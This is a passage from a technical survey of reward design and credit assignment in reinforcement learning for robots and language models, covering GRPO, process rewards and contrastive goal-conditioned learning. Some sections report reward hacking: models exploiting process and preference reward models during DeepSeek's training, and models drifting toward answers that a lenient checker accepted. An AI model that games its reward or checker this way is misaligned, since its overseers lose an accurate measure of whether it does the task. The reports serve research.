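Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a failure that is harder to notice because the success rate goes up. A robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but sometimes opened the upper one. The researchers fine-tuned its policy in simulation using the final success probability from Robometer, another robot reward model, and compared this with training on the simulator's own success check. The table shows changes in percentage points:

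| Reward | Correct drawer opened | Wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's success check | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The same thing happened when the researchers ran the policies on a real arm. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials before training, 24% after training with Robometer and 10% after training with the success check.

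Robometer scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. It had looked accurate beforehand because the figure across all failures was 85%, but most of those failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise.

A simple formula explains why both outcomes became more common. If training maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the best new probability of an outcome $o$ is

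$$P_{\text{new}}(o) \propto P_{\text{old}}(o)\,\exp\!\big(R(o)/\tau\big)$$

where $R(o)$ is the outcome's reward and a smaller $\tau$ means stronger optimisation. The initial policy opened the correct drawer in 17% of attempts, the wrong one in 14% and neither in 69%. Suppose that either drawer scores 0.8, other failures score 0.2 and $\tau = 0.6$. The formula multiplies the weight of both drawer outcomes by $e$, and the new probabilities are 30%, 25% and 45%. Training has turned clumsy failures into successes and convincing failures alike.

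Before training, the researchers used this reasoning to predict which of three block arrangements would cause trouble in a stacking task. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong block from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they predicted, but did not raise it in the other two. A designer can run this check using only the initial policy's attempts.

Luo and colleagues also found a fix. They re-rendered each attempt with every object the instruction did not mention back in its original place, and had Robometer score the new images, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Correct openings rose by 14.1 points and wrong ones by only 1.9. The fix needs no extra labels, but it does require redrawing the scene, which is possible in a simulator but not with an ordinary camera.

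### Asking only whether the task is done

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* that vision-language models are better at answering questions about images than at producing precise progress scores. Their method, VLMeg, therefore asks a general model, GPT-5.5, one yes-or-no question about an episode.

To make that question easier, the method uses a video model, adapted with three to five expert videos, to generate a video of the task succeeding from the robot's current starting position. If none of the robot's camera images closely resembles the end of this video, the episode counts as a failure and the program does not query GPT-5.5. Otherwise, GPT-5.5 receives the most similar image, the starting image and the final frame of the generated video.

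Reference images raised the model's accuracy from 42% to 100% in a test on closing a tap. The model detected only 20% of successes when the arm was in an unusual position, but it made no mistakes when the arm was close to its position in the expert video.

The researchers trained robots from scratch on 12 simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. VLMeg outperformed RoboReward, Robometer and three other progress models on all 12, and its advantage was clearest on tasks that required precise contact. Several of the other models also did fairly well at closing doors and drawers. On three real tasks, where a person could step in to help the robot, success rose steadily with VLMeg but not reliably with RoboReward, which had trouble telling near-successes from successes.

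The evidence supports using a dense score to guide exploration and a separate check to decide whether the task is done. It does not show that a success detector can replace a dense reward, because VLMeg also rewards the robot at every step for following the generated video, and the rival models were not given this reward. The robot found too few successes to learn efficiently without this term, but when it was the only reward, the robot could score highly by copying the arm's movement without moving the object.

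### Progress scores as potentials

When a learned progress score is used as a potential for reward shaping, its errors can waste training time but do not change which policy is best. If the model wrongly gives a high score to a useless position, the robot gains reward for arriving there but later loses it.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* tests two ways of using the same kind of learned score. Small vision-language models compared pairs of images from seven simulated tasks, and a network learned a score from their choices. One group of agents received the score directly, added to the sparse task reward, and another received it through potential-based shaping.

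The models chose correctly only 48% to 75% of the time, and always choosing the same position would have been correct 49.5% of the time. One model preferred the second image in at least 80% of comparisons. Using the score directly still helped on two tasks, about as much as the potential did, but it interfered with learning on three others, while the potential sped up learning on all five. On the last two tasks, where the choices were no better than chance, agents with the potential did slightly better than agents with the sparse reward alone, and using the score directly made results worse.

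In another test, which involved opening a door, the researchers replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set. Learning became noticeably faster once 60% of the choices were correct. Even when every choice was wrong, agents with the potential eventually learned the task.

A potential can also come from very few demonstrations. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, track points on the gripper and the objects in five demonstration videos, and have a language model write a short program that turns their positions into a progress score. The table shows successes in 20 trials on a real arm. ReWiND is a progress model trained on a large robot dataset and the same demonstrations:

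| Task and training time | Sparse reward | ReWiND | Potential from five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box, 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Insert a peg, 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Insert a peg, 60 minutes | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb, 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The same score also worked after the researchers moved the box, turned the camera or used a different box. In each case, the robot succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 trials after half an hour of training. These results show that a good dense score can save a lot of time on a real robot. They do not isolate the benefit of the potential, because ReWiND's score also comes from a different model.

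Xu and colleagues modified the usual potential because, under it, a robot that drops an object at the last moment gets the same total reward as one that never picked it up. They added a second potential that rises at each milestone and never falls. Their proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged does not cover the end of an episode, when the milestone rewards would have to cancel out, as they would with any other potential.

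Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, also limit the influence of the progress score by using it only to train the initial value function, for the first 200,000 of 50 million steps. This is close to Wiewiora's account of shaping as a first guess, and it avoids running a large model throughout training.

The robot receives a reward only when its progress score reaches a new maximum, so falsely high scores are a particular problem. In the sequence 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, the robot would earn 0.8 for the third score and could earn almost nothing for real progress later. The program therefore discards scores far above their neighbours. On simulated household tasks, the full method improved success by up to 5 percentage points over fine-tuning with sparse rewards, and by up to 10 on unfamiliar tasks. Most of this improvement seems to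 come from a separate bonus for confident actions, while the progress score mainly made the robot more efficient.

### Which signal suits which task

If success is easy to check and the pretrained policy sometimes succeeds, the success signal is the best place to start. SCORE shows that this signal can be enough when simulation provides a very large number of attempts. On a real robot, where attempts are scarce, success visitation matching has the strongest evidence as an addition to the success signal, because it helped on real tasks where that signal alone failed. It also needs no outside model.

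A progress score from images is more useful when successes are too rare to learn from, as they were in the first 20 minutes of the peg and box tasks. Using the score as a potential is safer, especially if nobody has measured the model's accuracy on the task. Using the score directly as the reward can work when the model is accurate, but the designer has to check that hovering near the goal never gives more reward than finishing.

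Adding a potential does not correct a wrong success signal. Robometer's score in the drawer task was an outcome reward, so adding a potential to it would not have made the wrong drawer any less rewarding. When a vision-language model judges success, the evidence favours giving it reference images and testing it separately on failures that look like successes.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots and found that the best ranked finished attempts well enough to select or filter them. Their step-by-step scores were less reliable because the scores tracked how much time had passed in an attempt more closely than how much of the task was done. None of the models signalled when the part of the scene that decided the outcome was not visible in the video.

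## Credit assignment in the training of language models

A program can check the answer to a maths problem, so developers often train language models on such problems without a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The language model writes an answer, the program tests it, and the reward is usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The learning algorithm then has to spread this outcome reward over every token in the answer.

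### One advantage for the whole answer

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does this in the simplest way. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

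Suppose that four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is also 0.5:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | (1 - 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 |
| Second | 0 | (0 - 0.5) / 0.5 = -1 |
| Third | 0 | -1 |
| Fourth | 1 | +1 |

The update raises the probability of every token in the first and fourth answers, including any false start the model later corrected. It lowers the probability of every token in the other two, including the correct steps before the mistake.

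Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. DeepSeek used groups of 16, in which a single right answer gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong one about -0.26. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets all 16 answers wrong in about 85% of groups.

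GRPO omits PPO's learned value function, which is usually a second network about as large as the model. DeepSeek argues that predicting the reward from a partial answer is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In its test on competition maths, PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ did considerably worse than GRPO, but PPO with $\lambda = 1$ nearly matched it. At $\lambda = 1$, the final reward reaches every token at full strength, as it does in GRPO.

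### Why equal credit works

Averaging over many answers removes much of the error. Suppose half the answers to a problem are right. A stock phrase that opens every answer gets +1 as often as -1, so its updates roughly cancel. A useful substitution that appears in 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones gets +1 three times as often as -1, for an average of +0.5. Minsky thought that dividing credit equally would produce a weak learner, but his example started from random programs. A pretrained language model already solves some of the problems, so its groups of answers contain both successes and failures to compare.

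The best-known evidence is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from a pretrained model with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. During 10,400 training steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although none of these changes was directly rewarded.

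This shows that outcome rewards with equal credit can produce very large gains, though finer credit might have added more. The starting model also contributed a great deal. DeepSeek notes that its pretraining data contained many worked solutions, including answers from OpenAI's models that people had posted on the web.

### Longer tasks, weaker signals

Zhang, whose survey covers research up to July 2026, gives these typical lengths. A turn is one response from the model, usually followed by a reply from its environment, such as the output of a tool:

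| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 1 | 200-800 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 1 | 1,000-5,000 |
| Harder competition maths (AIME) | 1 | 10,000-30,000 or more |
| Simulated housework and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5-20 | 5,000-30,000 |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 10-30 | 30,000-100,000 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench) | 20-100 or more | 100,000-500,000 or more |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50-100 | 200,000-1,000,000 |

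If a single tool call of 200 tokens decides the outcome of a 100,000-token episode, 99.8% of the tokens that share the credit had no effect on the outcome. Averaging over many episodes could still separate the tool call from the other tokens, but long episodes take a lot of compute to collect and soon diverge, so the same decision seldom comes up twice. The survey cites the RAGEN experiment, in which agents trained on one final reward began repeating the same safe actions. No general formula gives the rate at which the signal weakens as episodes get longer, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the gradients of different steps vary together.

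### Rewarding each step

A process reward model scores every step of a solution. Early versions learned from steps that people had marked as right or wrong, as in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. Human labels are expensive, so a later method, Math-Shepherd, has a language model finish the solution several times from each step and labels the step correct if enough of these continuations reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after the third step and none after the fourth, the fourth step probably contains the mistake. OmegaPRM saves computation by using binary search to find the error.

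These labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. A strong model may recover from a wrong step, which then counts as correct, while a weak model may fail after a good step.

How a program combines the step scores also matters. Suppose a four-step solution with one bad step scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and a correct two-step solution scores 0.9 and 0.9. Adding the scores favours the faulty solution by 2.8 to 1.8. The PURE method instead values a solution by its worst remaining step, which favours the correct one by 0.9 to 0.1.

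DeepSeek used neither process reward models nor learned outcome reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that the models being trained learned to exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models to keep up would also have taken more computing power and complicated the system.

### Measuring a step with extra rollouts

A developer can also skip the reward model and evaluate each step with the Monte Carlo estimates described earlier. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) let the current model finish the answer nine times from the end of each reasoning step, and credit every token in a step with the change in the success rate. The estimate is unbiased but noisy. When the true success rate is 50% both before and after a step, the estimated change has a standard error of 24 percentage points.

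Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely changed the chance of success, so most tokens should receive almost no credit. They also tested how well PPO's value network could identify the steps that mattered. Given five possible next steps, the network picked the best one only slightly more often than chance for most of training, even though it scored well on a standard measure of overall fit. Its estimates may have reflected how easy each problem was rather than which steps helped.

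On two maths datasets, VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods when trained on the same number of episodes. The extra rollouts made each round of training up to five times slower for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and up to twice as slow for one with 7 billion. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time on the small model and two-thirds of the time on the large one.

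### Counting the cost of the extra rollouts

These timings don't show whether the extra rollouts would be better used for additional ordinary GRPO training. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* with 1,668 training runs on six small models, giving each method the same number of generated tokens or the same computing time.

To compute their main step reward, they cut an answer at five points and generate four continuations from each. The 20 continuations average about half the answer's length, so together they use about ten times as many tokens as the answer. Continuations therefore used 91% of the budget, leaving enough for 50 updates, compared with 584 for GRPO.

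After the same number of updates, the step reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead of GRPO. With equal budgets it was well behind, as these averages over 12 runs show:

| Continuations per cut | Accuracy relative to GRPO, equal tokens | Accuracy relative to GRPO, equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | -14.9 points | -7.8 points |
| 2 | -11.2 points | -5.1 points |
| 1 | -6.8 points | -2.2 points |

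The gap is smaller when the methods get equal time because a computer can generate continuations in large batches and does not train on them. In these comparisons, training stopped when the faster method had used up its tokens. Singh and colleagues instead gave four versions of the step reward as much time as GRPO needed to use all its tokens. None beat GRPO, though a version modelled on VinePPO came within 1.1 points of it.

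The step reward also pointed in the right direction. In a separate set of runs, its update agreed closely with an independent estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy. The agreement stayed above 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect, even when giving the step reward a large weight cut accuracy from 25% to 12%. The policy moved much further from its starting point with the large weight than with a small one, which suggests over-optimisation.

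Choosing better questions was an improvement that took less compute. A small predictor estimated the model's chance of solving each of 24 candidate questions, and the program trained mostly on those closest to 50%. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another with the same number of tokens, but did not help significantly on the other four models with the same pool of questions. The gain came mostly from faster early learning. On the first model, it had largely disappeared after twice as much training, and doubling GRPO's learning rate worked equally well.

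The equal-budget tests are the strongest evidence against step-level credit for short maths answers. They conflict less with the VinePPO results than they seem to, because Kazemnejad and colleagues reported their time savings relative to PPO and used models already fine-tuned on the task. The equal-budget tests used models with at most 4 billion parameters and answers of at most 768 tokens. Equal credit should work best on answers this short, so the tests provide little evidence about longer tasks, such as a software repair that takes 100 turns.

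### Credit for an agent's turns

For agents that use tools, researchers usually assign credit to whole turns. Several methods do this without additional rollouts:

- **GiGPO** looks for moments when different episodes reached the same state, such as the same web page, and compares the returns that followed each choice. It can't help with states that occur only once.
- **IGPO** rewards a turn for making the correct answer more probable according to the model.
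- **CriticSearch** shows a language model the finished episode and the reference answer, and has it judge each search.
- **HCAPO** has a language model look back over a finished episode and imagine how other choices would have turned out.

CriticSearch and HCAPO apply the idea of hindsight credit to text, but a language model's judgement replaces the measured probabilities of the original method.

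Replaying an episode gives firmer evidence of which steps mattered. *TrajEvolve* (2026) removes one step from a successful episode, reruns the remaining actions and checks whether the task still succeeds. In one example, an agent had to put a clean knife on a side table and began by opening two irrelevant drawers. The task still succeeded without the four steps this took, so they received no credit. GRPO would have rewarded them as much as picking up the knife.

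Zhang points out that most methods fail to separate bad decisions from reasonable attempts to gather information. Opening a drawer, for example, may have been a sensible way to look for a knife. Deleting steps also doesn't show why an episode failed, so *TrajEvolve* trains a separate model to find the first mistake in failed episodes.

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, combine a language model's judgement with real rollouts. Their method, PROVER, works in three steps:

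1. A language model compares a successful episode with failed attempts at the same task and picks out up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference.
2. The program restores the environment to its state before those turns and runs the agent eight times, then does the same from the state after them.
3. If the success rate is higher after the turns, the program adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of their tokens.

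If two of eight rollouts succeed from the earlier state and six of eight from the later one, the tokens between them get an extra 0.5 in credit. The language model only selects where to measure success rates, so a bad selection wastes rollouts but usually adds little credit.

The table shows average success on household tasks, online shopping and answering questions by search, for agents with 2 and 4 billion parameters:

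| Method | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra rollouts as PROVER | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| GiGPO | 55.5% | 59.9% |
| Rollouts at fixed points (SPO-chain) | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| CriticSearch | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Extra rollouts did not help GRPO, so PROVER's improvement came from how it used them. The improvement also depended on choosing the right turns. When the researchers chose turns at random, the larger agent did better than with GRPO on search, worse on shopping and about the same on housework.

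The comparison is less strict than the one for maths answers. PROVER's training steps took 10% longer than GRPO's on household tasks and 62% longer on search, and it also had to run the language model that chose the turns. The reported variation comes from repeated evaluations, so it doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ. PROVER keeps only positive estimates, which biases the credit upwards. If the agent succeeds half the time from both states, chance alone produces a positive difference in about 40% of cases.

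The two studies fit Zhang's conjecture that precise credit assignment becomes more worthwhile as tasks get longer, but they differ in too many other ways to confirm it. Repeated training runs would help, though only 10 of the 42 papers the survey audited in full reported any.

### A signal for every token

Distillation gives much denser feedback by training a student model to match a teacher's predictions. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token at each position. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses the same model in both roles, so it doesn't need a stronger teacher. The teacher copy sees a reference solution, while the student sees only the question.

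In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher copy instead sees feedback on the student's attempt. This could be a compiler error or a failed test, as *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) explains. The teacher does not write a new answer. It goes back over the student's answer and predicts each token again with the feedback in view. The method, called SDPO, minimises the difference between the two sets of predictions, which *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) writes as

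$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $f$ is the feedback. Training changes only the student's side. The effect is that of a policy gradient in which token $y_t$ has the advantage

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the student's program reads one item too many from a list. At the faulty comparison, the student gave "<=" a probability of 0.6 and "<" a probability of 0.3. With the error message added to its context, the same model gives them 0.15 and 0.8. The advantages are $\log(0.15/0.6) = -1.39$ and $\log(0.8/0.3) = +0.98$. Tokens whose probability stays the same get an advantage of zero, so the credit goes to the faulty comparison.

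This ratio resembles the one in hindsight credit assignment. If the feedback showed only that the answer was right, and the model's predictions were perfectly calibrated, the ratio would measure how much each token raised the chance of success, but this is not guaranteed for real models. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, points out that the score measures how extra information changes the model's predictions, which need not match how a different token would change the outcome. For example, a teacher that has seen a reference solution may give a low score to a different method that also works. In the Salesforce tests, the 10% of tokens about which the model was least certain received 57-71% of the total credit and blame, although their scores were the least informative about the quality of the reasoning.

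*VERPO* (2026) compares SDPO with GRPO using about the same amount of compute, roughly 10.6 GPU-hours per task. On five tasks with a 1-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 47.9%, SDPO 18.2%, and VERPO, the paper's own method, 50.3%. A model this small may be too weak to learn much from feedback on its own mistakes, so SDPO's low score may not carry over to self-distillation in larger models.

### When a log cannot settle the credit

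Hindsight methods often work from a text log of what the agent read, did and achieved. Zhang proves that such a log may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or did harm. The proof describes two worlds that produce identical logs, although the action helps in one and does harm in the other.

Suppose an agent either uses a tool or skips it. Its environment has a hidden setting, A or B, with equal probability, and the log doesn't record it. In every logged episode, the agent used the tool under setting A and skipped it under setting B, and it always succeeded. The worlds differ only in what would have happened otherwise:

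| Hidden setting | Logged action | Logged result | Other action in world 1 | Other action in world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Use the tool | Success | Failure | Success |
| B | Skip the tool | Success | Success | Failure |

In world 1, using the tool would always succeed and skipping it would succeed half the time, so the tool's average effect is +0.5. In world 2, these rates are reversed and the effect is -0.5. No amount of logged data can distinguish the two worlds, so a language model that reads the log can only guess which one it came from.

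The example requires the agent's choice to depend on something missing from the log. If the agent chose at random based only on the logged text, it would sometimes use the tool under setting B and sometimes skip it under setting A, and the average results would show the effect. The proof therefore applies to old logs from people or other systems, and to records that omit part of what the agent saw. It is not an objection to GRPO when the model samples its own actions from text that the program records in full.

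*Learning What to Skip* (2026) similarly proves that if a system always runs every component, we can't tell from its logs whether leaving one out would have been safe, because the logs contain no runs in which one was left out.

PROVER solves the problem by restoring the environment and trying both actions. For teams of agents that communicate only through text, *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows that a program can rerun any decision exactly if the log contains everything that affects what happens next. A live website or a changing database usually breaks this condition. Even for a single model, feeding the same text back in may not reproduce the model's exact internal state, so Zhang recommends measuring the noise with several identical reruns.

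### What people still design

Rewarding checked outcomes removes the need to reward intermediate steps, but people still have to define success. DeepSeek assembled 26,000 maths questions with known answers, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems, 17,000 programming problems and 8,000 bugs to fix. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily check them. The format of a question also affects the reward. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, and when it is right, GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess.

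Test suites take more work to build. DeepSeek collected problems from programming competitions that do not publish their tests, so it had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. It discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then kept the remaining tests that caught known incorrect solutions. A faulty solution unlike the known incorrect ones could still pass and earn the full reward.

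Designers also still write rewards for side conditions. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek trained R1 with an additional reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

A training environment such as a browser or a software project can take seconds or minutes to reset, and methods such as PROVER also need to save and restore its state partway through a task. If an agent can send real messages or change real files during training, the designer has to contain the effects of its mistakes.

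Singh and colleagues first used a lenient answer checker, which looked for a final answer in a box but accepted the last number in the text if there was no box. During training, models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A checker that accepted only boxed answers stopped the drift without lowering accuracy. The flaw was harmless in itself, but it could have distorted comparisons between methods, and it shows that a model can drift into behavior that its checker allows, even when nobody is trying to cause this.

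Rewards that rely on a model's judgement are easier to exploit, as in the medical test of written grading criteria described earlier. DeepSeek saw reward hacking when it trained for too long on a reward model of human preferences, so it used that reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. The company considers this problem unsolved for tasks such as writing, which have no reliable checker. For those tasks, it used human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

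## Learning without a task reward

The methods described so far need a reward, a demonstration or a judgement about the task. An agent can instead learn from whatever outcomes its actions produce. A robot that fails to push a box to a target has still pushed it somewhere, and the recorded episode shows how to get a box there.

### Relabelling failures

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) trains a policy and an action-value function that take a goal as an extra input. After each episode, the program stores every step twice, once with the goal the agent was pursuing and once with a goal it reached. It recomputes the reward for the second copy, which is valid because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose.

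In their simplest example, the agent flips one bit per step and gets -1 for every step that does not produce the target pattern. Suppose that it starts at 000 with the target 110, and flips the third bit and then the first:

| Step | Bits afterwards | Reward with goal 110 | Reward with goal 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | -1 | -1 |
| 2 | 101 | -1 | 0 |

Under the original goal, both actions look equally bad. The relabelled copy contains a success, so the agent learns that flipping the first bit turns 001 into 101. After training on many different goals in this way, the network can generalise to goals it has never reached.

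With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion patterns. An untrained agent sees at most 41 of them in a 40-step episode, so its chance of reaching a random target is less than one in 26 billion. A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the task with up to 13 bits, and the same agent with relabelling solved it with up to 50.

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only on whether the arm succeeded. Without relabelling, the arm learned none of the tasks, and adding a bonus for reaching rarely visited states led to some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, it solved all three almost perfectly. Simple shaped rewards based on the box's distance from the target failed with and without relabelling, and some of those agents learned not to touch the box.

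The lifting result relied on starting half of the training episodes from a recorded state in which the gripper already held the box. When *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the three tasks without this starting state, relabelling alone always failed on one of them. Relabelling can only teach outcomes that the agent already produces, so it provides no goals in the air if the box never leaves the table. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that lifting could be learned without the recorded state if some of the targets were on the table.

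### A value function from a classifier

Hindsight experience replay still computes a reward for each goal and spreads it backwards by temporal-difference learning. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed both steps in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains a classifier to recognise which future states follow from a given state and action.

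For each recorded step $(s,a)$, the program picks a state $s^+$ from later in the same episode, choosing nearer states more often in line with the discount factor. It also picks a state $s^-$ from the future of some other, random step. One network turns $(s,a)$ into a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, another turns a future state into a list $\psi(s')$, and their inner product is the score $f(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s')$. Training maximises

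$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(f(s,a,s^+)\big) + \log\big(1-\sigma(f(s,a,s^-))\big)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. The best possible score for a goal $g$ is

$$f^*(s,a,g) = \log\frac{p^\gamma(g \mid s,a)}{p^\gamma(g)}$$

The numerator is the discounted probability of being at $g$ in the future after taking $a$ in $s$. This is also the action value for a reward that the agent earns by reaching $g$ and staying there. The denominator is the same for every action, so it does not affect which action is best.

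Suppose the goal makes up 2% of the sampled futures after one action, 1% after another and 0.5% overall. The scores are $\log 4 = 1.39$ and $\log 2 = 0.69$, so the policy learns to choose the first action. The ratio is close to the one in hindsight credit assignment, but here no reward multiplies it.

When the door opens in a corridor episode, the method pairs taking the key directly with the open door, so credit does not have to travel back one step at a time. The coin flips also have no effect if the state does not record them, because the method ignores rewards.

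The estimate is flawed because it describes the average behaviour of all the policies that collected the data, whatever goals they were pursuing, rather than that of a policy trying to reach $g$. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that each round of training approximately improves the policy if the program discards some of the examples, but discarding them could make the results worse in practice, so the main experiments kept them.

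The experiments compared the contrastive method with hindsight experience replay, goal-conditioned behavioural cloning and a model that predicts future states. Only the contrastive method solved the hardest robot-arm task, moving an object from one bin to another. The predictive model was best at steering the four-legged Ant robot through a maze, where the goal was just a pair of coordinates.

### Practising only the hardest goal

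An agent that can pursue many goals would seem to need easy ones to practise on. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, instead gave a contrastive agent one difficult goal and had it pursue that goal in every episode. The policy update still used many goals taken from past experience. The table shows the average number of episodes before the first success:

| Task | Episodes before first success | Successes by a random policy |
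|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 | 0 in 600,000 episodes |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 | 0 in 600,000 |
| Insert a peg | 15,895 | 0 in 600,000 |
| Cross a spiral maze | 11,724 | 0 in 400,000 |

The arm learned to move its hand, then to push the object, then to pick it up, all before it had ever reached the goal. Practising the single goal worked better on all four tasks than practising a mixture of easy, medium and hard goals that people had chosen. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, rarely reached the goal, whether it used a sparse reward, relabelling or a hand-written dense reward. The dense reward rose during training, so the agent trained on it was making progress even though it rarely reached the goal.

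Liu and colleagues could not explain why this worked. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. If training makes $\phi(s,a)$ equal to the average $\psi$ of the states that follow, then maximising the score is the same as maximising the discounted sum of

$$\psi(s_t)^\top\psi(g)$$

which measures how similar each visited state looks to the goal. The agent therefore does maximise a dense reward, but one that training produces and keeps revising. At first almost every state looks like the goal. States on failed attempts gradually lose their similarity, so the agent moves on to places it has not ruled out. Once it succeeds, the states along the successful path become more similar to the goal and the agent follows that path again. Optimistic initial estimates encourage exploration in Q-learning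 in much the same way.

They tested this by giving a patch of a maze the same representation as the goal. The agent often made a detour to the patch, even in episodes where it also reached the real goal. The explanation fits these small mazes well, but it does not guarantee how quickly an agent will find a goal in a larger environment.

### Deeper networks

Most reinforcement learning agents use networks of two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that an agent spent near its goal:

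| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Arm, hard bin picking | 38 | 219 |

The larger network improved the humanoid's result in the big maze about a thousandfold, but the ratio is that large only because the humanoid almost never reached the goal with the smaller network. Even with the larger one, it spent less than 6% of its time at the goal. The gains on open ground and in the Ant maze are more impressive, because behaviour there went from near-failure to fairly reliable.

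The deep agents beat SAC, two relabelling methods and two imitation methods on eight of ten tasks. In the other two, both humanoid mazes, SAC learned faster at first, but the deep agents eventually reached a similar level. Extra depth did not help SAC or the relabelling methods, which suggests that the contrastive objective matters as well as the size of the network. Depth also brought little benefit when agents learned from a fixed set of recordings. On open ground, using 64 layers raised the humanoid's training time from 1.5 hours to 11 hours.

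### Towers and dense rewards in 2026

A goal that requires many stages is still hard to reach directly. Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, place the representations on a sphere and calculate intermediate goals between the current state and the final one. In the simplest case, these are evenly spaced along the arc, so two intermediate goals on a 90-degree arc lie at 30 and 60 degrees. The full method also applies a learned rotation, because going from one state to another can be easier than going back.

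The number of intermediate goals changes as the agent gets closer. This was essential, since agents with a fixed number made little progress on a tower of eight cubes. The adaptive agent learned to build that tower in simulation by applying forces directly to the cubes, and it built towers of up to five cubes with a gripper. It was the only one of six methods to succeed on every gripper stacking task. All of these agents received exact positions, so the results do not show whether the method would work from camera images or on a real robot.

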